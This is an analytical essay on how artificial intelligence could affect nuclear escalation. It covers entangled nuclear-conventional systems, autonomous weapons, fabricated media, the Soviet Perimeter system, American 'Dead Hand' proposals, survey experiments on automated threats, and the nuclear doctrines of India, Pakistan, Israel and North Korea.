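Many weapons, satellites and command networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces, an overlap that analysts call entanglement. Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead, and American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missiles. An attack on such a system, even if meant only to weaken conventional forces, can look like the start of a nuclear attack.

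Fetter and Sankaran give two examples of inadvertent escalation that could occur in the same war over Taiwan, even with all the equipment working as intended. The United States might bomb China's regional missiles to protect its ships. Because some of those missiles can carry nuclear warheads, Chinese leaders might think the United States was beginning to destroy their nuclear forces. China might attack early-warning satellites to weaken regional missile defences, and American leaders might think China was trying to blind the United States before a nuclear strike.

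AI could make such attacks more common by making them seem more likely to succeed. Targeting software might also rank a command post highly because the post handles a lot of military radio traffic, if the software has no data showing that some of that traffic concerns nuclear weapons. A human planner could make the same mistake, but software that produced hundreds of targets a day would leave less time to check each one.

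Cyber operations add further ambiguity because a spy and a saboteur may break into the same network in the same way. An engineer who finds hostile code in a nuclear communications system might be unable to tell whether it is meant to copy messages or block them. Fetter and Sankaran warn that leaders could mistake intelligence gathering for preparation for a first strike. They also describe how a state might disable one system to prove that it could, then threaten the rest.

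American policy gives rivals reason to worry about sabotage of their missiles. "Left of launch" operations aim to stop missiles before they are fired, and according to The New Republic they have come to include cyberattacks and sabotage as well as air and missile strikes. CSIS's *AI at the Nexus of Nuclear Deterrence* predicts that AI will make such operations more effective, but acknowledges the risk of misinterpretation and unintended escalation. A government that expects sabotage may suspect it when a missile or a radio link fails for ordinary reasons.

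Cyberattacks are still an unreliable way to disarm a nuclear power. Just before its 2022 invasion, Russia disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network that Ukraine was using, but Ukraine still defended itself strongly. An attacker can't properly test a cyber weapon on its target in peacetime, and the victim may fix the vulnerability once someone has exploited it. For these reasons, Fetter and Sankaran doubt that cyber weapons would give a state much more reason to start a nuclear war, although a state that had already decided to attack might use them to limit retaliation.

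The war in Ukraine also shows that attacks on nuclear-related systems need not lead to nuclear use. Chernavskikh and Palayer report that Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia revised its doctrine in 2024 to mention drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use, but it did not respond to these strikes with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed the strikes with an attempt to disarm Russia. If the United States had caused similar damage, Russia might have seen it as the start of such an attempt.

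Separate networks for nuclear and conventional forces would reduce the danger, but they would be very expensive. States could also replace a few large satellites with many small ones, so that losing some would matter less. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that commercial networks such as SpaceX's Starlink could back up nuclear communications. That would make the communications harder to destroy, but it would also give a nuclear role to a network that armies use in conventional wars. Some states might instead pledge not to attack each other's nuclear command systems, though they would need to know which systems the pledge covered.

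### Autonomous weapons and the speed of a crisis

Leaders in a crisis communicate partly through what their forces do. If a navy loses a ship and then holds its fire for a day, the other side has time to apologise or withdraw. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, could remove that pause.

In one hypothetical scenario, two nuclear-armed states have armed drone boats in the same strait. One boat mistakes a sudden turn for an attack and fires. The other side's boats fire back, as designed, and both fleets send more drones. Within ten minutes, one side has lost a destroyer with 300 people aboard. No leader ordered any of this, but each government sees what looks like a deliberate attack. By the time one of them calls to explain the first shot, the other is dealing with the loss of the destroyer.

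Militaries have practical reasons to accept this risk. Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that autonomy is especially useful when jamming cuts the link between a weapon and its operator. Waiting for approval may also cause a commander to lose to an opponent whose weapons act without it.

This speed could affect nuclear forces even if no drone came near them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that a government might fear losing a conventional war before it could make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority in advance. Time pressure also makes people rely more on quick, intuitive judgement when they most need to question what they are told.

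The same article gives reasons to doubt that this will happen. Leaders generally want to keep control over escalation, and armed forces want weapons that work, so they may refuse to deploy systems they can't test properly. The loss of a drone might also be easier to overlook than the loss of a crewed aircraft. The article acknowledges that the evidence is too limited to settle the matter. It suggests that states confident in their ability to retaliate will take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces. If so, the governments whose small arsenals are easiest to track may also be the most tempted by risky automation.

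### Fabricated recordings, messages and orders

Generative AI can fake a president's voice, a video of missile trucks leaving their base or many radio messages. A forged voice alone should not be enough to launch a nuclear weapon where crews check codes, as American crews do. An intruder getting into the network is a more serious danger. Fetter and Sankaran report that in the 1990s the Pentagon found an electronic back door that might have let an intruder send launch orders to American submarines. Conventional units may have weaker checks, so a forged order could start fighting that later becomes nuclear.

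A forgery could also influence leaders through ordinary news. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fabricated story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel said the story was false, and nothing further happened. The forgery was only text, and the two countries were not in a crisis. A realistic video released during a war would be harder to dismiss, especially if the public had seen it and demanded a response.

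Decision-support software could make a forgery more convincing. It may draw on public sources as well as secret ones, and 200 accounts might repost the same false video. If the software counted these posts as 200 reports, or summarised them as "multiple sources", an officer could mistake one forgery for several independent reports. A state that uses false radio traffic to hide its launchers could have a similar effect, by making it look as if far more missile units were preparing to fire.

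People who know about forgeries may also reject genuine messages. A leader might appear on video to say an explosion was an accident, and the other side might suspect the video was fake. Officials could check it over a secure line, but that takes time they may not have.

There is no well-documented case of a fabricated recording bringing a state close to nuclear use, so this danger is more speculative than the others. It would probably be greatest when combined with another error. If a fake video of missile crews preparing to fire led officers to expect an attack, a single false alarm would then look almost like proof, as in the earlier Bayes example.

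## Automatic retaliation and why a state might want it

A surprise attack that killed a country's leaders could prevent retaliation even if most of its missiles survived, because there might be nobody to give the order. A government can guard against this by arranging for retaliation to go ahead without its leaders. The Soviet Union built a system to do this in the 1980s, and two American writers have proposed a version that uses AI. A state could also use automatic launch more aggressively, since rivals may find a nuclear threat easier to believe when a machine would carry it out.

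### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet system, officially named Perimeter but often called Dead Hand, stayed partly dormant until senior officials switched it on in a crisis. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) draws on interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system. He explains that the General Staff, the highest military command, activated it by sending a message to a special radio station. The message contained part of the unlock codes that stop lower-ranking officers from launching missiles on their own authority.

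According to Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, the system then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If they registered one, it checked its communication links to the General Staff. If a link still worked and there were no more signs of attack for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down, because somebody was presumably still alive to order a counterattack. If the links were dead, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, possibly a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.

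If the counterattack went ahead, a radio order launched command rockets from silos or mobile launchers up to 600 miles away. These rockets flew over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and sent launch orders directly to the nuclear missiles below, which could fire without any action by their crews.

In a test of Perimeter on 13 November 1984, a command rocket sent a signal that launched a second missile. American intelligence watched the test and saw what looked like two ordinary launches 40 minutes apart. The system went on duty in 1985.

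Perimeter did not require AI because it used fixed rules. Its two main checks were not fully independent, because a single warhead that hit Moscow by accident could have set off the sensors and cut the links to the General Staff at the same time.

### What Perimeter was for, and what is disputed

Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped build Perimeter, told Thompson that it was meant to prevent a tragic mistake. After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and impact. With Perimeter, leaders who received an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. An explosion at home is much easier to confirm than a distant launch. On this account, Perimeter reduced the pressure to launch on warning, much as hidden submarines do.

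The secrecy around the system fits this explanation. The system could have frightened the Americans only if they knew about it, but the Soviet military did not tell even its own arms negotiators. Thompson adds that the Soviets feared the United States would find a way to disable it. However, the explanation comes from people with reasons to defend the system, and nobody has shown that the system ever calmed a Soviet leader in a real crisis.

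Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated. Yarynich stressed that the people in the bunker could launch but did not have to, and said the high command had rejected earlier designs that needed no people. Both men could be describing the same system and disagreeing about whether an officer with a checklist, cut off underground after an apparent nuclear attack, has a meaningful choice. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in the bunker, Yarynich could not say.

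The American approach relied more on people. For three decades, the United States kept a command post in the air at all times, with a crew who could order retaliation themselves, and told the Soviets about it. Blair also reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

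Perimeter's present state is unclear. Military Review's *System "Perimeter"* reports that a modernised version was on duty from December 1990 to June 1995. But Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has described the system as improved and functioning. In ABC News's 2009 article *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, Thompson said it was still in place but on lower alert. None of these accounts describes AI in the system.

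### The proposal for an American version

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States may need an automated response system because its president has less and less time to respond to an attack. Stealthy cruise missiles are hard to detect, and hypersonic weapons are fast and can manoeuvre in flight. A president who has six minutes at most may be unable to understand an attack, choose a response and send the order before the command system is damaged.

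They considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, or put missiles close to its rivals so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. Under the fourth option, the president would choose responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct it. They acknowledged that AI often fails and that it could not learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program learns the board game Go.

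Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, gave more detail. Soon after taking office, a president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of the choice that best fitted the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary about the switch. As a safeguard, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they did not.

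This proposal is riskier than Perimeter in an important way, because Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, while the American system would respond when its sensors reported incoming weapons. Automatic mode would therefore be launch on warning without a person to question the warning. The algorithms that had to agree might also share mistakes, like two sensors that rely on one model. And if nobody had foreseen the type of attack, the system would have to choose the closest available response.

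The best part of the proposal is having the president rehearse the decision in advance. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president facing an attack would be making the decision for the first time. A calm discussion beforehand could well improve that decision, but such a discussion does not require automatic launch.

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputes the premise that new Russian weapons have changed the balance. He argues that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle gives leaders more warning than an ordinary ICBM because it is slower over a long flight. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but not an air base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast have threatened Washington for decades.

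O'Brien also doubts that a machine could judge an attack during a war. A Go program has complete information about the board, but a military system would depend on sensors that an adversary would feed false information before the fighting and partly destroy once it began. People would struggle with this too, but he thinks a computer could do far worse. He prefers mobile command posts, longer flight times for the president's aircraft, or sealed letters for submarine captains like those the British prime minister writes. A submarine with such a letter provides much of the assurance that Perimeter was meant to, and its captain can wait for days to find out whether the attack was real.

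Chris McGuire, a former American official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI will greatly help early warning but that the decision to launch must stay with the president. He recalls suggesting in 2021 that the United States renounce AI for nuclear decisions. Defence officials, he says, found the idea strange and asked why anyone would hand such decisions to AI. One possible reason is that doing so could help a leader win a confrontation.

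### Why giving up control can make a threat believable

Suppose a nuclear-armed state seizes part of a neighbour's territory and threatens a nuclear strike on anyone who intervenes. If the states it threatens can retaliate, carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so their leaders may conclude that it is a bluff and intervene.

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a way around this problem, which he called the "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader can make nuclear war more likely to start against his wishes, for example by putting forces on high alert, so he does not have to convince anyone that he would start one deliberately. The danger grows for both sides, and the side less willing to bear it backs down.

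Even a small risk of nuclear war could be enough to deter a government from intervening. If it thinks nuclear war would be 100 times as bad as losing the territory, and simply weighs the expected losses, it should back down whenever intervening adds more than one percentage point to the chance of nuclear war.

A leader can also remove the choice altogether. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that automated launch comes closer to throwing out the wheel than older methods do. Public threats, high alert and delegation to junior officers all still depend on a person who might refuse to fire. A computer will not take into account that a launch would be suicidal unless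 somebody programs it to.

The tactic fails if the other driver does not see the wheel thrown out, or has already thrown out his own. It is also weaker if a leader can secretly switch off the automatic retaliation system, because he can then still back down.

The risk of a mistaken launch can also weaken the threat. Suppose a government believes the machine is 60 per cent likely to launch if the government intervenes, and 30 per cent likely to launch by mistake if it does not. Intervening then adds only 30 percentage points to the risk. If the chance of a mistaken launch rose to 50 per cent and the other figure stayed the same, intervening would add only 10 points, so the government would have less reason to hold back even though the machine was more dangerous. This might not hold if backing down would persuade the other side to turn the machine off.

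### Testing the idea on British MPs and citizens

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more persuasive. Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

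In the human version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, a computer would make it, and Russian AI would launch a weapon if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated one the system was also switched on.

The researchers ran the experiment three times. Each member of the public read one version of the threat, while the MPs read both in random order. The researchers removed the sentences about who would make the final decision from the second and third studies because that wording might have exaggerated the contrast.

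| Sample | Expected chance of a Russian launch if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Expected risk of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation (p < 0.001) | Lower with automation (p < 0.05) | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
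| 117 MPs, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | 9 points lower with automation (p ≈ 0.02) | No significant difference |

The effect on public belief is the strongest result, because it appeared in both public samples. The evidence on backing down is weaker. In the first study, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed crossing the line under the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent under the human one, but the second study found no significant difference in support. The nine-point gap among MPs is statistically significant, meaning that a gap that large would appear only about 2 per cent of the time if automation made no difference. But the sample was small, and the gap is a net shift of only about ten people.

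Most respondents would probably have taken the same position under either threat. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz's August summary of the research, calls the effects "meaningful but modest" and notes that large percentages of both MPs and the public did not change their views. In the first study, 42 to 47 per cent of people supported crossing Putin's line, whichever threat they read about.

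Oddly, automation made MPs more willing to back down without making them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a machine that nobody could bargain with, or thought that such an unusual threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. They did not test either explanation. With a sample of 117, the study could also have missed a small effect on how likely MPs thought a launch was.

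The results from the first public sample are also puzzling. Automation made respondents think a launch was more likely if NATO crossed the line, but it raised their estimates of a mistaken launch if NATO did not cross it by about as much. If the two answers are comparable, crossing the line added about as much risk under the automated threat as under the human one. Respondents who turned against crossing it may have been reacting to the general danger rather than to the threat itself.

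A survey also cannot reproduce the pressure on a government whose ally has been invaded. The researchers told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, but a real government would struggle to confirm it.

### The incentive to bluff

If rivals are more likely to back down when they believe a state has an automated launch system, its leader could claim to have one without building it. That would offer some of the leverage without the risk that a malfunction starts a war. Rivals know this, and that leaders dislike giving up control, so they have good reasons to doubt the claim.

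Rivals could not easily check a state's claim that its retaliation is automatic. The state would not show them the source code, because they might find a weakness to exploit. A test would show that the system can launch a missile, but not that it is switched on in a crisis. As the 1984 Perimeter test shows, observers can learn little from watching missiles fly. Even an inspector who had seen the software would not know whether someone had changed it since. A promise to keep a person in control is hard to check for the same reason.

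Rivals would have to rely on spies, intercepted messages and judgements about the leader. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be more believable from a leader who was losing a war or did not trust his own military. A public announcement would also put his reputation at stake, since rivals who caught him lying would be more sceptical next time.

A claim to have an automatic retaliation system could deter intervention even if other governments doubted it. If a government thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the system was real, and a 90 per cent chance that a real system would launch, intervening would carry an 18 per cent risk of a nuclear strike. Many governments would find that unacceptable. Others might decide that the leader was bluffing, and if they were wrong, it might be impossible to stop the launch in time.

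States that doubt they could retaliate after losing their leaders may be the most tempted to automate retaliation. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system, but outsiders do not know whether a machine or an officer would carry it out.

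## India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea: doctrine, command and AI

North Korea is the only one of the four with a published law that orders an automatic nuclear strike. India has published a short doctrine, Pakistan has explained its thinking mostly in speeches, and Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that any of them uses AI in its nuclear command system, but that means little because almost everything is secret. All four are adding AI to their conventional forces, and some of those forces share bases, aircraft or missiles with the nuclear ones.

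### India

Only the Political Council of India's Nuclear Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. An Executive Council under the national security adviser advises it and carries out its decisions. The government announced this structure in January 2003, and Saalman notes that it has published little since. The cabinet's security committee also approves alternative chains of command for retaliation, so on paper India has named successors in case its leaders are lost, but it has not said who they are.

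In the same announcement, India promised not to use nuclear weapons first and to answer a nuclear attack with massive retaliation. It kept the option to retaliate with nuclear weapons against a major biological or chemical attack, an exception that China does not make. The promise has since become less firm. In August 2019 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that India had kept to no first use so far but that its future policy would depend on circumstances.

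For decades India stored most warheads apart from their missiles, which made a quick launch impossible. Its newer Agni missiles come in sealed canisters, so crews can fit the warhead long before a crisis. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) report that some analysts see the canisters as a step towards launch on warning, and that India has reportedly negotiated with Russia for long-range warning radars. Neither proves that India is moving towards launch on warning, because canisters also protect missiles and make them easier to move, and warning radars also help shoot missiles down.

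The clearest link between AI and Indian nuclear weapons is in missile production. In February 2025 the director of a state missile laboratory said it was using AI to streamline production of several missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. Engineers can use such software to predict how a design will perform and to find flaws before assembly. An error at this stage might lead to a faulty missile, but software used this way does not advise anyone on whether to launch.

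Saalman's other examples are weaker. She describes the 26 Rafale Marine aircraft that India agreed to buy in April 2025 as AI-enabled and able to deliver nuclear bombs, but acknowledges that the exact nature of the AI is unclear. The Indian navy appears to be adding AI to the software that monitors propulsion, electrical power and damage on its next warships, including nuclear vessels.

Indian officials say almost nothing about AI in nuclear command. In 2018 a defence ministry task force mentioned nuclear warfare as one area for AI but gave no details, and a long official survey of military AI from July 2022 did not contain the word "nuclear". Indian diplomats refused to discuss the subject with Saalman. Patil and Rawat (2025), in *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks*, see no prospect of automation in India's NC3 in the short to medium term, because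 India has other political and military priorities and limited resources. Patil once worked in the secretariat of India's National Security Council, so his judgement may be well informed, but he and Rawat cite no official decision.

In May 2025, India told United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which concern conventional weapons, that human judgement and oversight were essential. It has made no equivalent promise about its nuclear forces, although the retired general Prakash Menon urged it in 2023 to declare that AI would never launch nuclear weapons autonomously. India should find such a declaration easy to make because it has renounced first use and so has less need to launch quickly.

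### Pakistan

Pakistan's National Command Authority, made up of senior ministers and the military chiefs, decides on nuclear use. The prime minister chairs it, but most outside analysts believe the army has the most influence. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 strengthened the army's position by creating the post of commander of the National Strategic Command. The prime minister appoints an army officer to the post on the army chief's recommendation.

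Pakistan has never published a full nuclear doctrine, but it openly rejects a no-first-use policy. Its conventional forces are smaller than India's, and it wants India to fear that a conventional invasion would end in nuclear war. In about 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general who then ran the organisation that manages the arsenal, described four conditions for nuclear use: India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory, destroys a large part of its army or air force, strangles its economy, or destabilises it from within. He gave no figures, so that India could not calculate how far it could safely go.

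The two doctrines require leaders to know different things. An Indian prime minister who kept the promise would need to know whether a nuclear weapon had exploded, which is hard to mistake. (The exception, a biological attack, is harder to identify because an epidemic may have natural causes.) A Pakistani leader would need to judge from confused reports of a conventional battle whether the army was close to collapse. If Pakistan used AI to compile those reports and the software overstated the army's losses, the error could make nuclear use more likely without affecting any nuclear system. This is an inference, as there is no evidence that Pakistan uses software for this purpose.

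No first use also reassures Pakistan less than it might, because India could attack first with the same missiles it keeps for retaliation.

Analysts believe that in peacetime Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its missiles and aircraft, so Kristensen and Korda count no warheads as deployed. How quickly Pakistan could put the weapons together in a crisis is unknown.

Pakistan's documented military uses of AI are in its conventional forces. The air force has set up AI research centres, and in February 2026 it held an exercise called Golden Eagle in which crewed aircraft worked with attack drones under heavy electronic interference. The army is investing in AI for reconnaissance, cyber operations and drones. The closest link to nuclear weapons is indirect. Su and colleagues, drawing on Pakistani writers, say Pakistan has developed a multiple-warhead missile partly to overcome Indian missile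 defences that use AI.

Pakistan has said more than India about human control. It wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and in 2024 it endorsed an international document calling for human control and involvement in decisions on nuclear use. It has not explained how this principle applies to its own command system.

### Minutes between the two countries

A simple formula gives the approximate flight time of a ballistic missile over a short distance:

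t ≈ √(2R ÷ g)

R is the distance, and g, the acceleration due to gravity, is 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula assumes flat ground, no air resistance and the launch angle that takes the missile furthest for its speed. It gives a flight time of five minutes from Lahore to Delhi (about 430 kilometres), a little over six minutes from Islamabad to Delhi (about 690 kilometres) and seven minutes from Karachi to Mumbai (about 880 kilometres). The engine's burn time could add about a minute, while a flatter path could shorten the flight.

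In the earlier American example, officers took ten minutes to assess an attack and brief the president. At that pace, a missile fired from Lahore would land in Delhi before the prime minister heard about it. If software cut the assessment to one minute and the briefing took two, the prime minister would have two or three minutes left, and the order would still have to reach the missile crews.

Launch on warning is therefore hardly feasible between these two states unless a machine makes the decision, which neither government has proposed. Both have more to gain from missiles and submarines that could survive an attack. The short flight times could still tempt a government to automate more of the process if it feared losing those forces.

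### Short-range weapons and central control

Pakistan first tested the Nasr, a truck-mounted missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, in 2011. Pakistani officials present it as an answer to Indian plans for a quick, limited invasion, since a threat to use a small nuclear weapon against tanks might seem more believable than a threat to destroy Delhi.

A missile with this range has to be near the fighting. If Indian tanks advanced at 10 kilometres an hour, they would cover the Nasr's range in six hours. In that time, a commander would have to report that the line was failing, the National Command Authority would have to meet and decide, and the warheads and arming codes would have to reach the launchers.

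Pakistan could send out the warheads before an invasion, but more officers would then hold complete weapons, within reach of Indian artillery and with radio links that India would be trying to jam. If the codes stayed in Islamabad, jamming could leave the missiles useless. If local commanders already had the codes, one frightened officer might start a nuclear war. Waiting until the invasion began would postpone this choice, but India might destroy the warheads on the road.

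Pakistani officials insist that all the weapons remain under central control, and there is no public evidence that they have given commanders advance authority to fire them. Even if that is true in peacetime, it doesn't show what would happen after two days of fighting. Indian drones with software that recognises missile trucks would make the problem worse by giving Pakistan a reason to move or fire the missiles sooner.

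In its nuclear doctrine, India promises massive retaliation even if Pakistan uses one small nuclear weapon against Indian troops on Pakistani soil. Pakistani leaders might doubt this threat because carrying it out would invite the destruction of Indian cities. A war could then go nuclear because each government expected the other to back down.

### The conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, which denied any involvement. Early on 7 May, India used missiles and guided bombs to attack nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it said were terrorist bases. Pakistan claimed to have shot down five Indian aircraft in the air battle that night. India later admitted losses but did not say how many.

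Both sides then used drones on a larger scale than in their earlier conflicts. India said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in one night, many probably to test Indian air defences. Pakistan said it brought down dozens of Israeli-made Harops, drones that circle over an area and dive into a target. On 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, and Pakistan fired short-range missiles and drones at Indian ones. Senior officers of the two armies agreed a ceasefire by telephone that afternoon.

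The strike with the clearest nuclear implications hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. India used the BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. The figure is physically plausible, because at about one kilometre a second the missile would cover 30 to 45 kilometres in that time, roughly the distance at which a ground radar can first detect something flying very low. But the adviser had a political reason to make India's attack sound reckless.

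Su and colleagues describe the BrahMos missiles as having AI-based guidance and target recognition. Their source is an article from a Pakistani research institute, which is weak evidence for a claim about Indian equipment. The BrahMos entered service with satellite navigation and a radar seeker, long before the current wave of AI. Even if newer versions use AI, the danger came mainly from the human decision to attack a base beside the nuclear headquarters.

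AI may have had a role elsewhere in the fighting. Indian officers have since said that AI tools helped them combine intelligence from different sources, and both countries' drones could have used AI for navigation. Public accounts do not show that these tools changed the outcome of any engagement.

False reports were easier to find. A fabricated video of Pakistan's chief military spokesman apparently admitting the loss of two jets received hundreds of thousands of views, and some Indian news outlets repeated the claim. A Pakistani government account posted video game footage as real combat. Indian television channels reported an attack on Karachi's port that never happened. The rumour with the most obvious nuclear implications did not need AI to spread. It claimed that India had hit a Pakistani nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. India's air force denied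 hitting the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it had no information of any leak from a Pakistani nuclear facility.

Nothing in the public record shows that AI or a fabricated video influenced India's or Pakistan's nuclear signals. On 10 May Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, but the defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. Two days later, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said India would not give in to nuclear blackmail. The most senior officers of both countries said afterwards that the conflict had not come close to nuclear use, though they may have been playing down the danger.

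### Conventional AI as the nearer danger

Sahar Khan, an independent analyst, argues in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (March 2026) that the near-term danger in the region comes from AI in conventional forces. She accepts that neither India nor Pakistan uses AI to run its launch systems or has supported autonomous nuclear decisions. But she thinks AI can still affect nuclear decisions by changing how fast the fighting moves and how vulnerable leaders feel.

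Drones are her most specific example. Drone flights across the border have become routine, which has made retaliation seem less risky. It may be unclear who launched a drone, especially when armed groups have them too. In a crisis, one side might blame the other's army for a militant's attack. Automated air defences might then respond to false radar signals before anyone had checked them. She also sees the dangers of missile tracking and cyberattacks, discussed earlier, in South Asia.

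Khan does not describe a case in which any of this has happened. The May 2025 conflict offers some support, since a conventional missile reached a base beside Pakistan's nuclear headquarters within four days. But the two governments also exchanged hundreds of drones and still stopped fighting. One conflict is not enough to tell which of these facts better predicts the next one.

Patil and Rawat want AI to offer suggestions in nuclear matters and never to act, but they argue that restricting autonomy in conventional weapons could be counterproductive because a delay can lose the initiative on the battlefield. They also report that India is combining precision weapons, satellite tracking and airborne sensors across nuclear and conventional roles, and they expect the same personnel to manage weapons that have both roles. This overlap weakens the case for treating the two kinds of force differently,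 so Khan has the stronger argument on this point.

### Israel

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, a policy usually called opacity. Since the 1960s its leaders have said that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, without explaining what "introduce" means. In 1969, by most accounts, President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that the United States would stop pressing Israel to join the NPT as long as Israel did not test or declare a weapon.

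The policy lets Israel deter its enemies, who assume the weapons exist, while giving neighbouring governments less reason to build their own. Israel has kept the policy despite much evidence that the weapons exist. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. In November 2023 a junior minister said that dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza was an option, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu suspended him from cabinet meetings.

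Because of Israel's opacity, outsiders also don't know who could order nuclear use. They usually assume that the prime minister would need the agreement of at least the defence minister, but Israel has published no such rule. The best evidence comes from the 1973 war. A former government adviser recalled that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, suggested preparing a nuclear demonstration and that the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused. If that account is right, one leader stopped another from moving closer to nuclear use.

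Israel has no declared doctrine. Analysts rely on educated guesses, and generally believe that Israel would use nuclear weapons only if the state faced destruction and that it keeps its warheads separate from its aircraft and missiles.

Much more is known about Israel's conventional military AI. In 2023 the Israeli military described a system called the Gospel, which recommends targets for analysts to check. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, which had interviewed six intelligence officers, reported that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. The military replied that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts examined each target independently.

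If the officers' account is accurate, people were formally in the loop during wartime but had little time to disagree. This does not show how Israel would handle a nuclear decision, which would be a single choice by a few leaders rather than one of thousands made by junior staff. Nobody has documented a connection between these targeting systems and Israeli nuclear weapons.

Missile warning is a more likely place for such a connection. Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel in 2024 and 2025, so Israeli engineers have recordings of wartime attacks, which developers elsewhere mostly lack. A classifier trained on these recordings might be better at recognising a launch, but not at telling whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. It is not publicly known whether Israel has built such a classifier, or whether its nuclear decision-makers would rely on it.

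Israel has made no public promise to keep humans in control of nuclear use. Such a promise would be hard to reconcile with its refusal to confirm that it has nuclear weapons.

### North Korea

Kim Jong Un has sole authority over North Korea's nuclear weapons under a September 2022 law. A command body whose members he appoints helps him decide on and carry out their use. If an enemy attack endangers this command system, Article 3 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided beforehand.

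North Korea's law describes nuclear weapons as a last resort but permits their first use in many situations. The country may launch a nuclear strike if it judges that a nuclear attack, or even a conventional attack on its leaders, is imminent. It may also launch one to stop a war from spreading or to gain the initiative. With conditions this broad, a wrong intelligence assessment could be enough to justify a strike.

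North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026. Kwon (2026) reports in *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers* that Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate authority over their use to the command body. Reddy (2026) reports in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* that the full text appeared online in November and confirmed his expanded powers.

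Press reports often conflate North Korea's constitution with its nuclear law. According to ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026), the amended constitution makes a launch automatic if a foreign attack kills or incapacitates Kim, but the wording it cites comes from the nuclear law. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* quotes Article 89 and the law separately, showing that the constitution allows delegation while the law orders the automatic strike.

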